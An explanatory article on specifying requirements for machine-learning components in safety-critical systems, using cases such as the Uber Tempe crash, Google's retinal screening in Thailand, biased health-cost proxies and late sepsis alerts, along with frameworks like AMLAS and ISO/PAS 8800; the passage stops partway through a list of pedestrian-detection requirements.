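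Developers can also leave out an attribute. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was that the car's human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

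Uber had restricted testing to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph and without heavy rain or snow, but allowed it at night. A 2016 US federal policy had recommended that an ODD include speeds, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions, and Uber's restrictions covered all four. The car was within every limit when it approached the woman on a dry, lit road at 45 mph.

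None of these restrictions concerned how pedestrians behave. The software could detect pedestrians, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from someone's movement if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. In Tempe, it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each switch discarded the record of her earlier positions. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact.

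People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and the operators' training covered such encounters. Yet the software apparently had no matching requirement. A heading for dynamic elements would at least have prompted Uber to ask whether the software needed one, and the company could then have made the software handle such pedestrians or chosen other streets.

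After the crash, Uber changed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks and to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the crash data through a newer version with these and other changes. In that simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

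### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's trial of a retinal screening model failed differently, because the clinics often could not produce images that met the model's quality thresholds. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe this problem in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, after observing and interviewing nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. Google had developed the model with scans from patients in the United States and India, and *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) describes the training images as high-quality lab images.

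MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system was designed to reject poor images, since a wrong answer could have been worse. But patients whose images were rejected, including some whose eyes looked healthy to the nurse, had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

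Rejecting images can have a large effect on a screening programme even if the model is accurate. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, and the system rejects the images of 20 and finds 90% of the other 80, which is 72 patients. If only half of the 20 reach a specialist, who identifies them all, the programme finds 82 of the 100. A report on the model alone would still give a recall of 90%, because it would count only the images the system accepted.

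A maker in this position can train the model on poorer images, improve the lighting and training in clinics, or change what happens after the system rejects an image. Google's team did the last of these during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that eye specialists began to review ungradable images alongside the patient's records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically.

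The list of conditions also needed to include internet speed, because the system sent images over the internet for processing. At one clinic with a slow connection, a nurse could screen only 10 patients in the first two hours.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study in Thailand's national programme, analysed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate for vision-threatening retinopathy. An ungradable image was one reason to refer a patient. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Google has since reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide with the model and has licensed it to partners in India and Thailand.

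### Detecting a departure from the domain

A model will usually produce an answer for any image it receives, including one from conditions its developers excluded. The system therefore has to detect when it has left its domain, or give that job to a person who can do it. Uber's software checked only that the car was on a mapped route, and the operator had to watch for bad weather. When the car neared the edge of the map, the software alerted the operator and slowed the car if nobody took over. The software could give this warning in advance because the edge of a map is already known, but fog can arrive without notice.

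Some monitors check conditions of the whole system, such as the vehicle's state or its surroundings, while others check the data that reach the model. Each kind can miss problems that the other would detect. A smear on the lens can spoil the image while all the weather readings stay within their limits. If the developers tested only on adults, a sharp photograph of a child's retina could pass an image quality check, so the software would also need the patient's age from the record.

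Most researchers represent an ODD as a space with one dimension per attribute, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. If a monitor checks each attribute separately, it accepts the heaviest permitted rain together with the highest permitted speed, even if the developers have no data on that combination. Some statistical methods instead draw a boundary around the recorded data. The paper leaves out neural networks that detect unusual inputs, because such a detector would need its own training, safety evidence and ODD. SMIRK's second model, which flags images unlike the training data, raises the same difficulty.

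The system also needs a planned response for when it leaves its domain. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes a separate stage for this in SACE, a safety process for autonomous systems. A car might slow down and stop, while a clinic might send the photograph to a specialist. Neither response helps if the list of operating conditions omits the one that matters. A monitor for Uber's stated restrictions would not have raised an alarm in Tempe, because the car met all of them.

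## Deciding which part of the job falls to the machine learning component

A car that must stop at stop signs needs a camera, software that finds the signs in the images, a record of what the car has seen so far, a planner and brakes. The system requirement doesn't specify how much of the work each part has to do. Engineers call dividing the work among the parts "allocation", and the error limits for a trained model depend on how they do it.

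### Dividing one requirement among the parts

Paterson and colleagues use such a car as their running example. The rule about stop signs alone isn't enough to determine the detector's requirements. As the car approaches a sign, the camera captures many frames of it and the detector gives an answer for each, so a miss in one frame may do no harm. The number of tolerable misses depends on the frame rate and on how the planner combines the answers. The distance at which the detector has to start finding signs depends on the car's top speed and on how well it brakes in bad road conditions.

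Engineers can also move work from one part of the system to another. For example, SMIRK's designers used the radar to time a collision and a hand-written rule to do the mid-air check. It is sensible to start by giving the model only the work that nobody can write a rule for.

The other parts should also allow for the model's errors, since perception built with machine learning will never be perfect, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). If the vision system can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down and move closer until it can. This requires the detector to report objects it can't identify and the planner to slow the car down for them.

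Hawkins and colleagues note that a backup without machine learning may reduce what the model has to guarantee. This works best if the backup and the model fail in different circumstances. A second camera running the same model would be a poor backup, because it would tend to miss the same pedestrians.

### The first two stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method that SMIRK's developers followed, gives a written procedure for allocation. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The first two steps below belong to AMLAS's first stage and the other three to its second.

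1. The team gathers four inputs: the system's safety requirements, including how much risk is acceptable, and descriptions of the environment, the system's architecture and the component's role.
2. From these, the team writes the technology-neutral component requirements.
3. The team translates them into model requirements, which must cover both performance and robustness and must concern the outputs that matter for safety.
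4. The team validates the model requirements against the intent of the component requirements, usually through expert review or simulation.
5. The team writes a justification that explains the difficulties of the translation and identifies anything the model requirements do not fully cover.

The inputs have to be quite detailed. For a cancer screening system, Hawkins and colleagues want the team to record how closely an independent clinician checks the output and which X-ray machines may supply the images. The team can base the acceptable level of risk on an existing system's performance, on standards, or on the views of people who know the setting.

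In their driving example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. They suggest several model requirements, including locating a feature within 5 pixels of its actual position. Suppose the camera is 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, as in the earlier stop sign calculation, and sits 1.5 metres above a flat road. At 50 metres, 5 pixels sideways is about 15 cm. But if the software estimates distance from where the feet meet the road, an error of 5 pixels up or down could place the pedestrian anywhere from 45 to 56 metres away. The requirement therefore captures "correct position" across the road but not along it. The team should explain this in the justification, and if they rely on the radar for distance, the radar needs its own requirement.

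Simulation can reveal other weaknesses before anyone trains a model. The team builds a simulated system that meets the model requirements and tests it in a range of scenarios. A simple stand-in for the detector that makes as many errors as the requirements permit would be enough. If it misses a pedestrian in scattered frames, the car may still brake in time, but the same number of misses in a row could cause a collision. The team would then need to add a limit on consecutive misses.

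Some component requirements can't be fully translated into requirements on the model. For example, whether the component meets a limit on response time depends on the hardware that runs the model, so the team can't test this on the model alone. Under AMLAS, such a requirement goes back to the system safety process, and the team also has to test the integrated component. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter rule, that each requirement allocated to the machine learning part should be covered by a model requirement, a data requirement or both. This would expose a forgotten requirement, but a limit on response time doesn't obviously fit either category.

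### What AMLAS leaves open

AMLAS assumes that the system safety process has already identified the right requirements for the component. If it hasn't, a team could follow every step and still build the wrong component. Paterson and colleagues, who include all six of AMLAS's original authors, therefore say that developers have to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also conclude in their survey that neither AMLAS, of which Hawkins was the lead author, nor SACE, its companion for whole systems, explains in detail how to write clear model requirements, assess them or demonstrate their traceability. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise metrics as an open question. This is a serious omission, because a model requirement consists largely of a metric and a threshold. Step 5 requires a justification, but an assessor has little basis for deciding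 whether it is good enough.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins suggest using satisfaction arguments, which explain in writing how lower-level requirements together meet a higher-level one. Such an argument would apply Jackson and Zave's formula to a particular system, though with a trained model the team can usually show that the relation holds only with some probability.

Writing the requirements takes several kinds of expertise. Paterson and colleagues report that researchers who applied AMLAS to AI Clinician, the sepsis system, found the first two stages a significant challenge. Clinicians, model developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as an unsafe treatment before they could work out how the model's recommendations might contribute to it.

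### Where car and aircraft standards put the step

Carmakers work with several standards that have different starting points. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault because the function as designed isn't good enough, such as when low sun blinds a camera. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to the AI system within the vehicle. Its users refine the safety requirements allocated to that system into AI safety requirements and support them with an assurance argument.

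Automotive SPICE is a scheme that carmakers use to assess how well their suppliers develop software. Since version 4.0 in 2023, it has included a process called MLE.1, in which developers turn software requirements into machine learning requirements, including requirements for data, and record links in both directions between the two. By the time MLE.1 begins, other people have already decided which requirements go to the machine learning component. A supplier could therefore do well in the assessment even if a requirement it carefully translated should have gone to another component, such as the radar.

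Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are still writing aviation's machine learning standard, ARP6983/ED-324. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), centers on the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them. Ordinary system development ends and machine learning development begins at this constituent. The presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

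The draft also restricts what engineers may allocate to a model. Aviation engineers grade parts by the effect of their failure, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect), and the draft can't be used for a constituent that needs grade A or B. Engineers who want to use a model in a more critical function would have to assign the critical part of that function to something else, such as an independent conventional channel.

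Guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, uses the idea of a constituent. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the constituent needs its own operational design domain, which also guides the selection of data. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and as of September EASA had not yet responded to them, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

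| Framework | Starting point | Who is responsible | What they have to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Safety requirements of the whole system | Safety engineers and model developers together | Component and model requirements, validation results, justification |
| ISO 21448 | The intended function of the vehicle | The developer of the function | A specification and design of the function, with its known weaknesses |
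| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements allocated to the AI system | The developer of the AI system | AI safety requirements and an assurance argument |
| Automotive SPICE, MLE.1 | Software requirements and architecture | The organisation under assessment, often a supplier | Machine learning requirements with links in both directions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (draft) | System requirements | The system team, which hands over to the model developers | Requirements for the constituent |
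| EASA (guidance and proposed rules) | Intended function and operating conditions | The company applying for approval | Evidence that the constituent meets the requirements allocated to it |

These frameworks mostly assign the step to an organisation or a process, so each company still has to name a person to settle disagreements between the model developers and the system engineers.

### How exactly to specify the component

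Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, question whether engineers need an exact specification for the machine learning component. Their field, formal verification, uses mathematics to prove that a system has a stated property. Such a property is much easier to write for a whole car than for its detector. For example, the property could be that the car keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving. This doesn't mention machine learning, and it is closer to what people care about. For testing the component, Seshia and his colleagues think it is enough to have a "likely specification", which engineers can infer from examples of the component's behaviour.

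Certification traditionally demands requirements at every level, down to the source code, but a trained model's behaviour can't be traced to requirements in this way. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges. Its working group included Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF. EASA (2026) also accepts that it may be difficult to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system.

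Neither side expects anyone to specify the model's internals, but they disagree about how exact the requirements at its boundary should be. That is their main difference. Loose requirements avoid false precision. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that high recall doesn't directly translate into safe operation, so a team that meets an exact figure may be too confident in its model.

Exact requirements have practical advantages, though. A supplier that builds only the detector can't test the whole car and needs to know when its work is finished. The system property is also hard to check on the road because, as Seshia and colleagues acknowledge, a car has to use its own sensors to measure its distance from objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian and no other sensor detects them, the check will pass. A simulator avoids this problem because it contains the pedestrian's true position.

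When a team following AMLAS validates its model requirements by simulation, it judges them by what happens to the whole system. It seems best to treat a component requirement this way, as a hypothesis about what the system needs, which the team can revise if the simulated system fails, for example if a car hits a person.

### Driving models without a separate detector

End-to-end driving models are a hard case for both views. These models turn camera images and other sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands, and developers train them largely on recordings of human driving. They may not have a separate detector whose recall anyone could measure.

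Seshia and colleagues' main proposal still works, because the minimum distance applies to any car. They also suggest tracing a system failure to find out whether the learned component was responsible, but this is less useful in an end-to-end car, where the answer would usually be yes and developers would learn little about what to repair. Testing also becomes expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a car has fewer than one serious failure per million miles, a company needs to drive about three million miles without one, and it arguably has to start again after retraining the model.

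A certifier could still write a technology-neutral component requirement, such as that the planned path must stop before the line at every stop sign. But a lower-level requirement for detecting signs would have no output to apply to. Developers can train the model to also output a list of the objects it detects, and then set a minimum recall for that list. However, the path doesn't have to depend on the list, so the model could list a pedestrian and still drive on.

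A separate checker is more promising. It could use its own radar to reject any path that comes too close to an object, although the radar would still miss some objects. Engineers could then specify the checker's distance rule exactly and the driving model only loosely. Seshia and colleagues seem to be right that a detailed specification of the driving model isn't feasible. But the checker needs exact requirements of its own, separate from those for the whole car, as certifiers would expect.

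### Work that nobody has to do

Allocation can fail even if every component meets its requirements. In Paterson and colleagues' example car, the detector's findings go into an object database with a finite capacity, so the software has to merge or discard some objects. Suppose the database can hold 50 objects and the detector correctly finds 60 people outside a stadium. The planner responds correctly to the 50 people in the database. But unless a requirement specifies which objects to keep, the car may fail to respond to the person nearest to it.

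A response-time requirement can be lost in a similar way. The model developers hand it back because they can't test it, and the system engineers assume the developers still have it. A simple precaution is to keep a list of all system requirements and name an owner for every part of each one, including the parts that somebody has handed back.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the Tempe crash as a notable case of inadequate safety requirements. Uber had, in effect, left emergency braking to the car's operator. The NTSB found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. That software also held back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, because Uber was worried about false alarms. In the crash, it detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car with only 0.2 seconds left.

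### Credit for human review

Hawkins and colleagues let a team set looser limits for a model if a person can catch its errors. But they want the team to account for automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

If a team overestimates how many of the model's errors the rest of the system will catch, the system can far exceed its error limit. Suppose a system may let through at most 1 dangerous error per 1,000 cases. The team assumes that a reviewer will catch 90% of the model's errors, so it allows the model 10 per 1,000. If the reviewer catches only half of them, 5 per 1,000 get through, which is five times the limit, even though the model meets its requirement.

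Reviewers also catch false alarms more easily than missed objects, because nothing on the screen marks a miss. Paterson and colleagues describe a new hazard that emerged after the introduction of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. The software could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the tissue. A doctor who checked only the diagnosis would have found nothing wrong. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis.

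The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will exclude human factors, which EUROCAE plans to cover in a separate report. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A team could check this by setting a measurable requirement for the human reviewer as well as the model. Before deciding how many errors the model may make, the team could insert known errors into realistic work, at the usual pace and with the usual interruptions, and count how many the reviewer catches.

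## Choosing what the model predicts

After assigning a job to the machine learning component, a team has to restate that job as something to predict. Suppose a telephone company wants to "reduce customer churn", meaning it wants fewer customers to cancel. Developers can't train a model on that goal because it doesn't specify what to predict, about whom or when. They first have to make six choices, and the answers below are one of many possible sets.

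| Choice | A possible answer | A way to get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to support | Which customers the retention team phones this month with a discount | Naming no decision, so that nobody acts on the predictions |
| Unit of prediction | One account | Overlooking a family that moves three of its four phones to a rival but keeps the account |
| Target | The customer cancels | Counting people the company cut off for not paying |
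| Time horizon | Within 90 days | Choosing 7 days when the team needs two weeks to arrange a call |
| Inputs | What the company has on record on the day of the prediction | Using requests for a final bill, which customers make after deciding to leave |
| Task type | Classification (leaves or stays, with a probability) | Predicting who will leave when the team needs to know whom a call would persuade |

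### One goal, three tasks

The task type changes who gets a call. A classifier estimates each customer's chance of leaving within 90 days. Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for modeling the time until an event, estimates when each customer will leave. A third kind of model estimates how much a call with an offer would lower each customer's chance of leaving.

Suppose the company has four groups of 100 customers and can call only one group. The numbers are invented.

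| Group | Leave within 90 days if not called | Median departure | Leave within 90 days if called | Customers kept by calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving abroad | 90 | Day 80 | 88 | 2 |
| Have a rival's offer | 60 | Day 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Unhappy with the price | 40 | Day 120 | 15 | 25 |
| Forgot they subscribe | 5 | After several years | 12 | −7 |

The classifier selects customers who are moving abroad, survival analysis selects those with a rival's offer, and the effect model selects those unhappy with the price. If each call, including the discount, costs $20 and each customer kept is worth $200, calling the first group loses $1,600, calling the second breaks even, and calling the third gains $3,000. Calling customers who forgot they subscribe would prompt some of them to cancel.

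The company needs to know the effect of a call, but this is the hardest of the three to learn. Each customer either gets a call or doesn't, so the company's records can't contain the effect for any individual. To estimate it reliably, the company would need to have withheld calls from some customers at random. Cancellations, by contrast, are already in the billing system. A team that settles for the classifier relies on the domain assumption that the customers most likely to leave are also the easiest to persuade, which is false in this example.

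### What published methods offer

Published methods give little help with this choice. In *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026) narrowed 129 articles from requirements engineering, data science and automation to 18 approaches. They divided the path from a business problem to a machine learning specification into seven stages: framing the problem, formulating the decision or question, choosing the task, and specifying data, constraints, evaluation and deployment.

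They rated each approach at each stage as strong (explicit guidance with a concrete mechanism), partial (a mention without a working procedure) or minimal. A second author independently rated six of the approaches. The two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and were identical for the task stage.

Fifteen of the 18 approaches list a task or an algorithm among their outputs, but none received a strong rating for explaining how to derive the task. Four received a partial rating:

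- GR4ML breaks business goals down into questions.
- AI Use Cases matches problems to broad abilities such as "prediction".
- BDDS looks for root causes in order to find the right question.
- SmartML selects an algorithm after somebody has chosen the task.

One passage of the paper names a different approach, Extended AMDiRE, instead of BDDS, but the ratings table and the main finding both refer to BDDS.

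Trabelsi and colleagues wrote a narrative review because they considered a systematic one infeasible, as the fields use incompatible terms. They stopped searching when new articles added no new kinds of approach. The review is good evidence that these 18 approaches, which include the widely used process model CRISP-DM, leave the step largely to judgement. It can't show how common the gap is among all methods, and it doesn't cover companies' unpublished procedures. The ratings also concern what a method's documents contain, not whether teams that follow it choose better tasks. The count of zero depends on a strict reading of the criteria, because the published summary of them counts guidance on selecting algorithms as strong, and SmartML arguably provides that. The reason for marking it down still seems sound, since SmartML has no way to check whether classification was the right task.

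GR4ML comes closest to covering the whole path. It has a business view, an analytics design view and a data preparation view, linked by "insights", which are model outputs that answer a business question. For the telephone company, the business view might go from "reduce churn" to "choose whom to call" to "which customers will leave within 90 days?" But GR4ML has no rules for turning such a question into a machine learning task. A healthcare trial exposed this gap between the business view and the analytics design view. According to Trabelsi and colleagues, practitioners have to rely on intuition at this step.

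They sketch some rules that could fill the gap. A question about which category something belongs to suggests classification, and a question about when something will happen suggests survival analysis or forecasting. The team then rules out tasks its data can't support, such as supervised learning without labels. These rules would help, but they wouldn't prevent the mistake in the churn example, which lies in the choice of question. "Who will leave?" is a reasonable question, and the rules would correctly make it a classification task, but the classifier would pick the wrong customers. Their recommendation to keep several formulations side by side and compare the data needs and drawbacks of each seems more useful here.

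### How one company settled on a target

A team may choose its prediction target largely based on the data it has. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a project at a company they call CarCorp, which sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. One of them worked as a data scientist at CarCorp's parent company for six months in 2017, and the fieldwork included more than 50 interviews.

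CarCorp wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Its definition of quality changed several times:

1. A good lead brings the dealer business.
2. A good lead is a person whom that particular dealer can finance. The task was therefore to match people with the dealers most likely to approve them.
3. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so a good lead became a person with a high credit score.
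4. CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. A good lead became a person with a score above 500, a threshold based on market analysis and word of mouth.

The task was now to predict which of the remaining people had scores above 500. Many of the known scores were near the threshold, between 476 and 525, and for people in this range the models predicted who was above 500 only slightly better than chance. The team couldn't tell whether a commercial dataset would help without buying it, and the project was eventually halted.

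Each substitution was understandable, but together they changed who might get a loan. The matching version would have sent most people to some dealer, while the threshold version might have kept people with scores below 500 from reaching one, even if a dealer would have financed them. Passi and Barocas don't call matching fairer, because it would have learned the dealers' existing biases. They report that the team did not explicitly debate these ethical effects.

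This is a single project, chosen because the reformulation was especially visible, so it can't show how often targets change like this. Interviews about failed AI projects, covered in a later section, also describe mismatches between the business problem and the technical task. A traceability record of each substitution and its reason would at least have let someone at CarCorp ask whether the 500 threshold still served the dealers.

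### Constructs and their measurements

A credit score above 500 is a proxy target, a recorded quantity that the model predicts in place of the one people care about. Social scientists have long worked with proxies, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. The quantity people care about is often a construct, something nobody can observe directly, such as health need or a teacher's effectiveness. A measurement model links the construct to things people can record, and every such link involves assumptions.

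Jacobs and Wallach show that even height needs assumptions. They write the *n*th measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. These errors don't average out to zero, and they depend on gender. Collecting more profiles would only make the wrong answer more precise.

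A model that learns a proxy accurately also learns the proxy's errors in measuring the construct. An ordinary test won't reveal these errors, because the test labels usually contain them too. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime. A model can score well on predicting arrests and still be wrong about who commits crimes.

### Health cost in place of health need

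US health systems use commercial software to select patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from nurses and doctors. Health systems want to select the patients who would benefit most, but this benefit is hard to learn from ordinary records. Developers therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need.

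*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year from insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were above the 97th percentile.

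The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and Black patients' experiences with the health system are likely reasons.

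They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

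| Target in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who compared these models only on cost would choose the first one, which selects the fewest Black patients. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the record. The count therefore probably misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score. None of the three targets shows who would benefit from the programme.

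Human review corrected little of the problem. Doctors saw information about patients who scored above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, while 18.3% would have been if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, using the same inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

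### Sepsis alerts that come too late

A prediction target can also have the wrong timing. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better with early treatment. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes so that hospitals can alert staff.

Researchers usually test sepsis prediction models on predictions made before a patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) argue that these predictions often come too late to be useful. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. An alert after such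 an order may add little to what clinicians already suspect.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 5% in the last row is also close to the share of all stays with sepsis (4.9%). Before clinicians acted, an alert was therefore about as informative as picking a patient at random.

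The model's inputs include antibiotics, so it can give patients high scores because a doctor has already started treating them. This is called label leakage, the same mistake as predicting churn from requests for a final bill. But leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The performance of a comparison model that didn't use clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that having less data early in a stay matters too. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cut-off, and patients with sepsis often had fewer hours in which to reach a high one.

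An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published on its positive impact on patients. Both findings could be true, because the Michigan study covered one medical centre and measured predictions rather than patients' outcomes. An alert might still prompt a busy team to finish care it has already started, but that would be a different purpose from early detection and would need a different test.

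The formal criteria may be a poor target even without leakage. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres reviewed descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, a definition many developers use for training labels. A model that predicted this onset perfectly six hours ahead would alert clinicians an hour after they would, on average, have started treatment. A model requirement for early detection should therefore count only predictions made before the first relevant order.

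### Testing a proxy

Despite these cases, a proxy can be a reasonable choice. The true target is often missing from the records, and sometimes nobody could record it. An employer can't look up which applicants will be "good" employees, so it might use the sales figures of people it has hired. Health has no single exact measure either. People who decide without a model also rely on proxies, and they may not write them down. Obermeyer and colleagues, whose remedy was a better proxy, still call cost a reasonable choice, because the programme aims partly to save money and sicker patients generally cost more.

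Developers can reasonably be expected to test the proxy before they rely on it. Jacobs and Wallach adapt a set of checks from the social sciences, one for reliability and seven for validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 paper, applies the same framework to language models used as judges to grade text.

| Check | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the measurement stay the same if the construct hasn't changed? | UK benefits software could count two monthly salaries as one month's income, depending on the date of the claim |
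| Face validity | Do the values look plausible? | Sicker patients generally do cost more |
| Content validity | Does the proxy cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Cost also depends on access to care |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that people have already validated? | Some teachers with excellent reviews got low scores from models based on pupils' tests |
| Discriminant validity | Does it vary with something it shouldn't? | Cost differs by race among equally ill patients |
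| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it leaves out? | Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Income mostly reproduces the link between social status and health, but not for wealthy students |
| Consequences | What happens when people act on it? | Fewer Black patients get extra help |

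Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, so a team still has to judge whether a weakness matters for its purpose. They also warn that agreement between two measures can mislead if both have the same flaw. Two scores based on cost would probably agree with each other and both understate the needs of people with poor access to care. A proxy that passes every check can also stop tracking the goal once developers optimise for it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem, which a later section discusses.

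Most of these checks need information besides the proxy, at least for a sample of cases. A small change to the product can sometimes provide it. *Gathering Requirements* gives the example of a smartwatch that detects falls and asks the wearer to confirm them. Embarrassed wearers may deny falling, which would put false labels in the training data. Separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now" would produce better labels.

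The telephone company can test its proxy with a small experiment. It calls a random half of the customers it had planned to call and compares how many in each half cancel. If each half were 100 people moving abroad, it would expect about 88 cancellations among those it called and 90 among the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If each half were 100 people unhappy with the price, it would expect about 15 cancellations among those it called and 40 among the others. The company would lose some customers whom a call would have kept, but it would also start collecting the data it needs to model the effect of a call directly.

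## Deriving error limits from a system safety requirement

After deciding what the model should predict, a team has to decide how often it may be wrong. If safety depends on the model, this limit should follow from the whole system's safety requirement. Typically, the team starts with the acceptable probability of a harmful event and gives each part of the system a share of it, called a risk budget. The team then converts the model's share into a limit developers can test, such as a maximum miss rate per image.

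Published derivations that include their numbers seem to be rare. Three of them concern a car at a pedestrian crossing, a car at a stop sign and a car keeping to its lane. All three are illustrations, not records of products on the road. Some of their limits don't follow from the reasons given, so the arithmetic is worth redoing.

### A pedestrian at a crossing

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start from a rule for the car, which must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. They derive three requirements for the component that detects pedestrians:

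- When the car is 50 metres away, the component identifies anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it.
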